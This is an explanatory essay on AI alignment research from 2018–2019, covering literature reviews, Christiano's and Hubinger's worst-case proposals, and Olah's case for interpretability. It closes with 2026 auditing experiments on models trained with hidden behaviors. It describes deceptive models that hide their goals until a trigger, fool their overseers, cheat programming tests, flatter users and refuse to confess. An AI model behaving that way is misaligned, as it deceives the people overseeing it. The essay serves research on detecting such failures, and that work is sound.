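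They also disagreed about how much tests on weaker AI systems would reveal, which affects how much people would need interpretability, though neither made that connection. Shah expected AI to improve gradually, with visible failures along the way, and valued being able to test safety methods on weaker systems first. Shlegeris doubted that such tests would cover the most important problems. He said some ways of controlling dogs don't work on people, so a method meant for a superhuman system may get no real test in advance. If Shah was right, developers could learn a lot from behavior, and interpretability would mostly help them find the causes of failures they had already seen. They would need evidence other than past behavior if Shlegeris was right, and looking inside the model is an obvious candidate.

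Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5%, and Shlegeris put it at 50%. Shlegeris attributed the difference mainly to disagreements about how well people would coordinate, how hard alignment would be and how suddenly AI would advance.

Shah also turned his written review into a talk, *What's Been Happening in AI Alignment*. He told his audience that he would cover a broad range of work instead of his own interests, to help them decide which parts of the field to explore. Some listeners would therefore have chosen a direction partly from a survey whose author had said he knew nothing about one of the options.

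### A yearly review for donors

*2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, by Larks, continued an annual series that began in 2016. The series was meant to help people decide where to give money. Larks compared the job to that of a securities analyst and to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities.

The 2018 edition reviews 17 organizations one at a time. A typical entry discusses what the organization's researchers published that year, then estimates its budget and how long its reserves would last. A final part covers papers from elsewhere. The edition has no heading for interpretability or any other technical topic, and the reviewer didn't describe any of the 17 organizations as specializing in interpretability.

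Of roughly 90 works that the reviewer discussed, only one is about explaining a trained model's outputs. It appears under CHAI. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that explanations can give a model away. Many explanations are based on gradients, which measure how much the output would change with a small change in each input. Take a model with $n$ inputs that computes

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

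An outsider who sees only outputs needs $n$ well-chosen queries to recover all the weights. The gradient is the list of weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, so a single gradient explanation reveals the whole model.

The reviewer noted that the paper is framed around holding AI models accountable by making them explain their decisions, and commented, "I think this is not very important". But the reviewer suggested that the result might help an AI learn what people value. Instead of asking a person many times whether they would pull a lever in some moral dilemma, the AI could ask which factors would make them more likely to pull it. The reviewer therefore found the paper useful for understanding people, rather than for understanding AI models, which is the purpose of interpretability.

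Psychlab, the first work in the AGI Safety Literature Review's paragraph on intelligibility, appears under DeepMind. The reviewer thought it could help make agents behave more like humans, and didn't mention using it to understand them. Filan's post on bottle caps and optimizers is also under CHAI, and the reviewer valued it because people don't want to create agents by accident. The entry on DeepMind's reward-modeling agenda covers the agenda's method but not its section on trust. The reviewer already knew the core ideas and thought the main news was that DeepMind's safety team had chosen this direction.

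The edition's bibliography lists at least three more papers with "interpretable" in the title, one of them by Doshi-Velez and Kim, but the reviewer did not discuss them. It doesn't include the 2018 article on the building blocks of interpretability by Olah's group, most of whose members worked at Google at the time. The three papers discussed under Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, are all about adversarial examples. The reviewer called seven papers excellent, including the ones on debate and on Christiano's method for amplifying weak experts, but none is about interpretability.

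The series was arranged by organization, which made interpretability hard to see because its researchers were spread across universities and companies. The reviewer also saw little point in donating to teams inside Google, since a small donor could not make much difference to them. Donors therefore had no practical use for an assessment of Olah's group, however good the group's work was.

Personal knowledge also played a part. The reviewer disclosed having been a summer fellow at MIRI and having friends at MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, among others, but not really at Google Brain. The reviewer suggested that readers worried about bias give more weight to organizations where the reviewer had no friends, but warned of also knowing less about them. Shah likewise told readers which fields he had not followed. Readers who skipped to the sections that interested them, as the 2018 edition encouraged,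 could easily miss both disclosures.

### What a newcomer would have concluded

The four checks give different results for Shah's review and the charity comparison. Interpretability has its own heading in Shah's review but not in the comparison. Its share of the text is tiny in both, about 2% of Shah's long version and one or two of the 90 works in the comparison, depending on whether Psychlab counts. Shah named two failures that interpretability might prevent, deception and a loss of corrigibility in untested situations. The charity reviewer named none and mentioned only one purpose for interpretability, accountability, which the reviewer considered unimportant.

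The last check is whether the proposals Shah described would fail without interpretability. Shah described most of them, such as learning preferences from human feedback or limiting an agent's impact, without mentioning interpretability. The clearest exception is the search for inputs that would make an agent incorrigible, where interpretability helps the adversary find them. Shah thought that solving this problem alone would achieve a lot of the value of the larger research agenda it belonged to, which makes anything the solution relies on more important.

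A reader of only the comparison of charities would hardly have known that interpretability was part of AI safety. Shah's review gave seven reasons to want it and one paper to read, so a reader would probably have concluded that interpretability was important and neglected. That is a reasonable guess, but the reasons show how valuable success would be, not how likely it was. The best source on how likely success was is Shah's remark in the 2019 interview that no existing technique seemed especially good. He did not include this remark in the written review.

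In the review, Shah advised readers to look up articles in the newsletter's spreadsheet. He had already told podcast listeners who wanted technical depth to pick a category there and read the papers in it. For interpretability, the spreadsheet was a better place to look than any of the yearly reviews.

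## Which alignment proposals of 2018 and 2019 needed interpretability to work?

Shah's review listed deception and a loss of corrigibility as failures that interpretability might prevent, but gave little space to the proposals that rely on it. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger developed the main proposals, starting from the problem that ordinary training shows only that a model behaves well on average. Chris Olah, whose group developed several of the best-known interpretability techniques, had his own account of how interpretability could help with AGI safety.

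### What average behavior leaves open

Suppose a model has gone through $n$ steps of training without doing anything unacceptable, and will face $m$ more steps in use. Hubinger estimated the remaining risk in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), a post that came out of research he did at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance. He gave the model a fixed chance $p$ of behaving acceptably at each step and treated every value of $p$ as equally likely at the start. After $n$ good steps, the chance that the next $m$ steps all go well is

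$$(n+1)\int_0^1 p^{\,n+m}\,dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

so the chance of at least one unacceptable act is $\frac{m}{m+n+1}$.

After a million good steps, a model has about a 0.1% risk of a bad step in the next 1,000 and about a 50% risk in the next million. Hubinger's starting assumption about $p$ is cautious, and real models might do better. His other assumption, that the model meets the same kinds of situations in use as in training, is generous. The calculation no longer holds if the world changes or if the model can detect that training is over.

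A worst-case guarantee would close this gap, because it is an assurance that a model never fails unacceptably on any input. It rules out behavior such as deceiving people or resisting correction. Hubinger, following Christiano, counted an honest mistake as acceptable, and even a failure to do anything interesting.

The worry that a model might notice the end of training comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They analyzed mesa-optimization, their name for training that produces a model that is itself an optimizer. Such a model may work out what training rewards and act as though it shared that goal, to keep training from changing its real objective.

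### Christiano's three techniques

Christiano had discussed this problem in February 2018, before the AGI Safety Literature Review came out. He called the difficulty of worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that people would fail to align AI built with ordinary machine learning. He worked on none of the three techniques he described and presented himself as an outsider explaining why he still had hope.

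He narrowed the problem to malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something harmful, and set aside benign ones, in which it is merely incompetent. He narrowed it further by assuming an overseer much smarter than the model, who could recognize a malign act when they saw it. He hoped to get such an overseer through amplification, in which a person answers questions with the help of many copies of a model.

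Adversarial training uses a second system to look for inputs that make the model fail, and then trains the model on them. But failures get harder to find. Christiano imagined that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds, so the 25th would take about a year and the 30th about 34 years. The world is far more complex than any training process, so the model might run into the 31st there next week.

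Verification requires an exact definition of failure, which DeepMind's agenda also named as an obstacle. Christiano suggested using a slow but reliable model of the overseer as the definition and proving that a faster model agrees with it.

The last technique, which Christiano called transparency, was to look inside the model. He illustrated it with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. After a few generations, the aliens have removed everyone who refuses, and every human they test solves the problems faithfully. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might learn that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a way to escape.

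Christiano thought transparency was more likely to work against malign failures than against ordinary mistakes. He argued that a harmful plan takes intelligence, which a network gets from training, so a part of the network that never did anything in training can't be intelligent. Whatever would cause the harm must therefore already be running on training data, if only to check whether to act yet, and people can look for it there. This partly answers the objection that an activation atlas made from ordinary photographs leaves out the dangerous inputs. But Christiano warned that the argument was subtle and easy to get wrong, and he didn't describe any method for recognizing such a check among millions of other calculations.

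One reader replied that transparency seemed to add safety without guaranteeing it, because nobody could be sure that the tools would reveal every possible failure in a form people understand. On that view, transparency supports trust in a system but isn't a core direction. Christiano himself asked a lot of the tools, suggesting that once they revealed a failure, developers could create examples of it and train it away. Like Shah in his 2019 interview, he warned that many rounds of this might remove the failures people can understand and leave the others. He advised any team that found even one potential catastrophe this way, and wasn't very confident in its methods, to treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

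None of the three techniques was indispensable in Christiano's account. He thought they complemented one another, and that all of them looked very difficult.

### Relaxed adversarial training

Relaxed adversarial training combines the search for failures with inspection of the model's internals, and Hubinger's version requires that inspection. Christiano had invented the basic scheme to deal with inputs that nobody can construct.

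His example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Its factors are unknown, though somebody may publish them one day. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees them. To trigger the bad behavior in training, an adversary would have to factor the number, but the model only has to multiply the two factors to check them. A cruder model might wait for a date, such as 2030.

Christiano's solution was to let the adversary describe a situation without producing it. "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" is such a description, or pseudo-input. The descriptions need limits, because an adversary that could answer "an input on which the model does something terrible" would make every model look unsafe, including good ones. Christiano wanted to limit them so that a good model could pass without much difficulty and a bad one would be easy to expose.

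Hubinger turned this into a training procedure. For a model $M$, it goes as follows.

1. The adversary, $\mathrm{Adv}(M)$, describes a situation in which $M$ is particularly likely to do something unacceptable.
2. The overseer estimates how probable it is that such a situation will come up when $M$ is in use.
3. The overseer estimates how probable it is that $M$ would act unacceptably if it did.
4. The product of the two estimates becomes a penalty, and training adjusts $M$ to reduce it.

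The post gives the penalty as

$$L_M = P_M\big(\mathrm{Adv}(M)(x) \mid x \sim \text{deploy}\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x) \mid \mathrm{Adv}(M)(x),\ x \sim \text{deploy}\big)$$

Here $x \sim \text{deploy}$ is a situation the model meets in use, $\mathrm{Adv}(M)(x)$ means that $x$ fits the adversary's description, and $C(M,x)$ means that $M$ acts unacceptably in $x$. $P_M$ is a probability as estimated by the overseer, which is an amplified version of $M$, in the simplest case a person who can consult $M$.

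The first factor concerns the world, such as how likely somebody is to factor RSA-2048. The second concerns the model, and nobody can determine it by experiment because nobody can produce the input, so the overseer has to work it out from how the model operates.

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when the overseer can't. Two models behave identically in training, but model A is honest and model B will turn against its users when it sees the factors. The overseer thinks 1% of situations in deployment will contain them.

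| Overseer | Second factor for A | Second factor for B | Penalty for A | Penalty for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see inside, trusts the training record | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Can't see inside, trusts nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Can see inside | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.00001 | 0.0095 |

If developers release only models with a penalty below 0.001, the trusting overseer approves both models and the suspicious overseer rejects both. Only the overseer who can see inside the models approves A and rejects B. The other two also can't steer training towards the honest model, because they give both models the same penalty.

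Hubinger preferred the suspicious overseer to the trusting one. He wanted the overseer to remain very uncertain by default and approve a model only when it could see enough to know that it would have noticed a problem. This would put the burden of proof on bad models but also, he recognized, on good ones. He concluded that the most critical requirement was the existence of some good, competitive model that can show an overseer that it is good. If no method can make models transparent enough for that, he wrote, the approach "seems to have little chance of working".

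He wanted the tools to reveal what the model knows about the world, which factors most affect its decisions, what it would do in situations that nobody can create, and, if it is searching for a way to achieve an objective, what that objective is. He distinguished between inspecting a finished model, rewarding a model in training for being easy to understand, and building one in a form that is easier to understand from the start. He expected to need some combination of the three.

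Like the helpers in recursive reward modeling, Hubinger's overseer gets its abilities from the kind of system it judges, so if $M$ is already deceptive, an overseer built from $M$ might be too. Hubinger suggested using an older copy that developers still trust. Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 training steps to go from trustworthy to able to fool its overseer. The trusted copy could then check the model every 999 steps. If it found a problem, it could run a binary search over the steps since the last check and find the faulty one in about ten examinations. Developers would restart training from just before that step.

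This is also the main reply to the objection that a deceptive model will fool the tools. Preventing deception means catching a change in a model that isn't yet trying to hide anything, which Shah hoped would be easier than dealing with a model that is already deceptive. The reply is sound, but it depends on knowing how long the safe interval is. An overseer who thinks the interval is 1,000 steps when it is 200 could be questioning a model that has already learned to fool it.

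A commenter raised the same worry as Shah in his interview, that a check used in training may teach a model only to pass the check. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He replied that the check has to work only until a model would become deceptive, so the danger is that training exploits the check's blind spots by accident, without a model actively looking for them, which he considered a solvable problem. He hoped to use the check to enforce a simpler property that rules out deception, such as myopia, where a model doesn't care about the longer-term effects of its actions. In 2019 nobody had shown that a check could enforce myopia in a capable model.

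Researchers have since tried a related idea on real networks, with an attacker that changes internal activations and so can provoke a failure without finding the input that would cause it. In tests on images and text, training against such attacks helped make models more robust to failures that the developers had no examples of. The method uses the relaxation from Christiano's scheme but has no overseer who understands the model, so it doesn't provide the guarantee Hubinger wanted.

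### Olah's case

Hubinger also wrote the fullest account of Olah's reasons for working on interpretability, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (November 1, 2019), after many conversations with him. Olah led the Clarity team at OpenAI, which worked on interpretability. Hubinger stressed that the post was his own interpretation, and Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description". Olah gave four benefits of interpretability, in order of importance.

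The most important proposal was auditing. Before releasing a system, developers could check what it had learned with every tool they had, and discard it and train another if it had learned the wrong thing. Olah wanted tools that catch problems reliably rather than by luck. His team measured progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another has to find out what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes.

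The next argument, which Shah's review also reported, was that interpretability could let researchers design models deliberately instead of by trial and error. Olah thought the change in habits might matter as much as the direct benefit. People who have only seen bridges made from piles of wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but after seeing an engineer calculate the loads, they would be alarmed by a bridge built without calculations.

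The third benefit Olah saw in interpretability was that people could give feedback on a model's reasoning as well as its answers, as when a teacher asks students to show their work. This would help with MIRI's problem of informed oversight, since the overseer could reward a model for being easier to follow. Olah and his co-authors had already warned in 2018 that a model trained this way might learn to fool the people inspecting it.

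The last benefit was what the Clarity team called microscope AI, which meant learning from a model that never acts. Google Translate produces translations, but a microscope would let people see what the system had learned about the languages. Olah agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscopes, and he was betting mostly on the other three benefits. He still thought a coalition with a big lead over its rivals might be able to rely on microscopes for a while.

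Auditing helps people trust a model but doesn't change how developers train it, so it is a supporting use of interpretability. Feedback on reasoning and microscope AI can't work unless people can read the network. Olah therefore ranked auditing above the two uses that would make interpretability a core direction. He also accepted that an audit might fail if the model was actively deceiving the tools, so his main use doesn't address the case that worried Hubinger most.

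### Would people still understand a much stronger model?

The other major doubt was whether interpretability would scale. Leike and colleagues had expected that people would need trained helpers to interpret a capable network. Olah was more optimistic, up to a point, that people could do it unaided.

Olah expected models to become harder, then easier, then harder again to interpret as they grow stronger. The simplest models, such as a straight line through some data, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Better models have clearer concepts, and Olah had found InceptionV1, the network in the activation atlas, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He thought this would continue up to about human level, after which concepts would remain crisp but become increasingly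 alien to people. Hubinger added that an amplified overseer might still be able to understand them.

Olah compared the whole task to turning a compiled program back into readable code. The result might be as big as Linux, but a person could read any part of it. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Wei Dai asked what it would mean for such code to be faithful, since a network computes with continuous numbers and most readable code doesn't. Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team answered that the readable version should be able to replace the network without any loss of accuracy. The team could round some weights and drop those that made no difference, but it did not want a simplified approximation. Goh said they were trying this on a fairly sophisticated vision model.

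Dai also thought that correcting a model's reasoning bit by bit sounded like a very inefficient way to write a program. Goh's answer didn't address this objection.

About a year later, Daniel Filan reviewed the post and found too little public evidence that the approach would work on powerful systems. Image classifiers seemed to use concepts close to human ones, but it was hard to be confident without knowing how a network builds them. Understandable concepts can also be hard to find. Neuroscientists, for example, still struggle to read human concepts from the wiring of the brain. Olah's team had by then published explanations of parts of a vision model, but they had inspected neurons and weights by hand, and Filan didn't expect that to scale.

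Filan proposed the game of Go as a test for microscope AI. Players had learned a lot from strong programs by watching their moves and their estimates of who was winning. As far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from the programs' internals. Mathematicians have a theory of the endgame, but nobody had checked whether the programs had learned it.

Olah had replied to this kind of doubt in 2019. People often told him that his methods worked on vision models but would fail on models that plan, use language, or are much larger. He thought some of these concerns were reasonable, but he recalled that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision models, and he worried that skeptics kept changing their standard. His progress is some evidence that the methods will extend to other models, but it is weaker evidence about planning and goals, which vision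 models don't have and which an overseer in Hubinger's scheme would have to read.

Some readers worried that better understanding would help people build powerful AI sooner. Olah conceded that it probably would, but expected the benefit to safety to be greater. So far the risk had been small. For example, his team had found a group of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curved surfaces and concluded that adding neurons at that point in the network might help, but other researchers had got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other changes.

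### Auditing games in 2026

Olah's auditing game has since become a standard way to test interpretability tools on language models. The largest recent example is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user, inventing citations on AI safety, or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behavior from documents describing it and others from conversations showing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either examples of discreet answers alone or those examples plus training that penalized confessions. The combinations make 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

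The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After its investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The team ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

Five of the tools worked on the target's internals. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations down into features that often have a recognizable meaning. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words. The logit lens shows the most likely next words, judging from the activations partway through the network's calculation. The last two tools were steering methods, which change the activations to push the model towards honesty or towards confessing.

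Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the internals. A helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued each as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. The table shows how the five internal tools did on average compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behavior | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
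|---|---|---|
| From documents | Milder | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| From conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| From documents | Harsher | −3.5 points |
| From conversations | Harsher | −3.8 points |

Internal tools helped most with the models that were easiest to audit. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Steering towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on them.

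Individual cases look better. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. The autoencoder had shown features related to regulation, which the auditor then asked about. However, two of the tools that don't need access to the model's internals succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

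The auditor's limits account for some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the task. The autoencoder turned up a good clue, features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might have used the clue, so these results may understate what the tools can do.

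Three of the internal tools read the target's activations on 50 general questions, which may reveal little about a behavior that starts only in particular circumstances. That might explain why no internal tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at one company and treated everyone else normally. This is a small-scale version of Christiano's problem. He argued that the check for the right moment must be running during training, but an auditor still has to choose data on which that check leaves a visible trace.

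*Pando* (2026), another set of test models, isolates what internal tools contribute beyond good questioning. An auditor with such a tool may do better only because it gets more out of the model in conversation. *Pando* therefore varied whether a model explained its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and compared each tool with questioning alone on the same budget. When the explanations were truthful, questioning matched or beat every internal method. When they were missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution stood out, the kind of calculation that links the shark's score to its teeth in the activation atlas. This fits Olah's argument, since people would want an audit most when they can't rely on what the model tells them.

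It is less clear what these results imply for models that nobody has tampered with. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also measures tools by how much they help an auditor, and cautions that results with planted behaviors can depend heavily on how researchers planted them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect narrowly trained models to be easier to audit than ones whose faults developed more diffusely. If so, auditing untampered models is harder than the task on which internal tools gave mixed results. The 56 models had learned to keep a secret, but not to behave well in training for the sake of a goal of their own, so none was deceptive in Hubinger's sense.

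The experiments also test only half of what a worst-case guarantee needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) points out that behavioral tests can show that a failure exists, by finding an input that causes it, while a thorough understanding of the computation could give evidence that no failure exists. The auditors in *AuditBench* always had a planted behavior to find. An overseer in Hubinger's scheme would have to examine a good model and conclude with confidence that there was nothing to find, which a success rate on planted behaviors doesn't measure.

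### What the surveys picked up

The survey and the agenda of 2018 contain most of the parts of Christiano's argument, but in separate places. Everitt and colleagues put Guy Katz's verification algorithm under security and feature visualization under intelligibility. Christiano had cited both. Leike and colleagues listed adversarial training as a remedy for reward hacking, and verification and interpretability as ways to establish trust. Christiano had tried to combine all three to produce a model that never fails badly, but neither document mentions this attempt.

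Hubinger's and Olah's proposals appeared in the second half of 2019, too late for either document to include. The *Alignment Newsletter* covered Olah's views in issue 72. A contributor drafted a summary of relaxed adversarial training. The summary concluded that progress in transparency was key, and added that an adversary would struggle without details of how the model worked. In a draft opinion, Shah was excited about more work on transparency but doubted that future models would divide neatly into a picture of the world, a search procedure and an objective, as one of Hubinger's schemes assumed. When Hubinger objected that this was a minor part of the post, Shah decided to leave his opinion out because he couldn't say clearly what bothered him.

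Shah's review of 2018 and 2019 included more than the earlier surveys. It described the search for inputs that make an agent incorrigible and also linked to Hubinger's post on Olah. Several of the uses it listed for interpretability match Olah's. The passage on interpretability didn't explain that Hubinger considered his own approach close to hopeless without transparency.

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (May 2020) compared whole proposals, including debate and recursive reward modeling. He judged each on outer alignment (whether it gives the model the right training objective), inner alignment, and whether it can compete with less careful methods in training cost and performance. Earlier work, he wrote, had mostly looked at one proposal at a time or had favored outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment. The AGI Safety Literature Review, which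 has a long section on value specification, fits the second description. Relaxed adversarial training is a proposal for inner alignment, so there would have been little reason to examine its requirements in a survey focused on choosing the right goals.
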